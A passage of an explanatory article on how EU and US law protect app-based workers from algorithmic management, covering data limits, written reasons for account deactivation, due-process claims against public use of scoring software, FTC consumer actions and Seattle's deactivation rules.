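- avoid processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collecting data while she is not working.

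These rules cover self-employed workers as well as employees. For employees, the directive also forbids using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on them, which could apply to a bonus that peaks on Sunday night. It does not ban personalized pay, and its limits on data would not stop a company from inferring that a worker is short of money from her hours alone.

The right to written reasons resembles the hearing that Oliver ordered, although the reasons usually come after the decision instead of before it. A driver who loses her account and wins her review two weeks later has lost two weeks' pay unless the platform compensates her.

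### Why *Clonce* would not help an American driver

The constitutional right in *Clonce* binds only governments, so a private platform owes its drivers no hearing under it. The right can still apply when a public body uses a company's software. Houston's school district scored teachers with a private firm's secret formula and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

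Private companies face a mix of consumer law and local rules. The Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel, and Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion. In July 2025, a federal appeals court had struck down, on procedural grounds, a commission rule that would have required companies in general to make canceling as easy as signing up. Such consumer law helps subscribers who want to stop paying, but it does little for workers who depend on an app for their wages.

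No general federal law gives workers the right to have a person review an automated decision. Since January 2025, Seattle has required delivery apps to have fair rules for closing accounts, give most workers 14 days' notice and let them challenge the decision before a human reviewer. But a courier whose account stays open while the software offers her slightly less every week has no decision to appeal.
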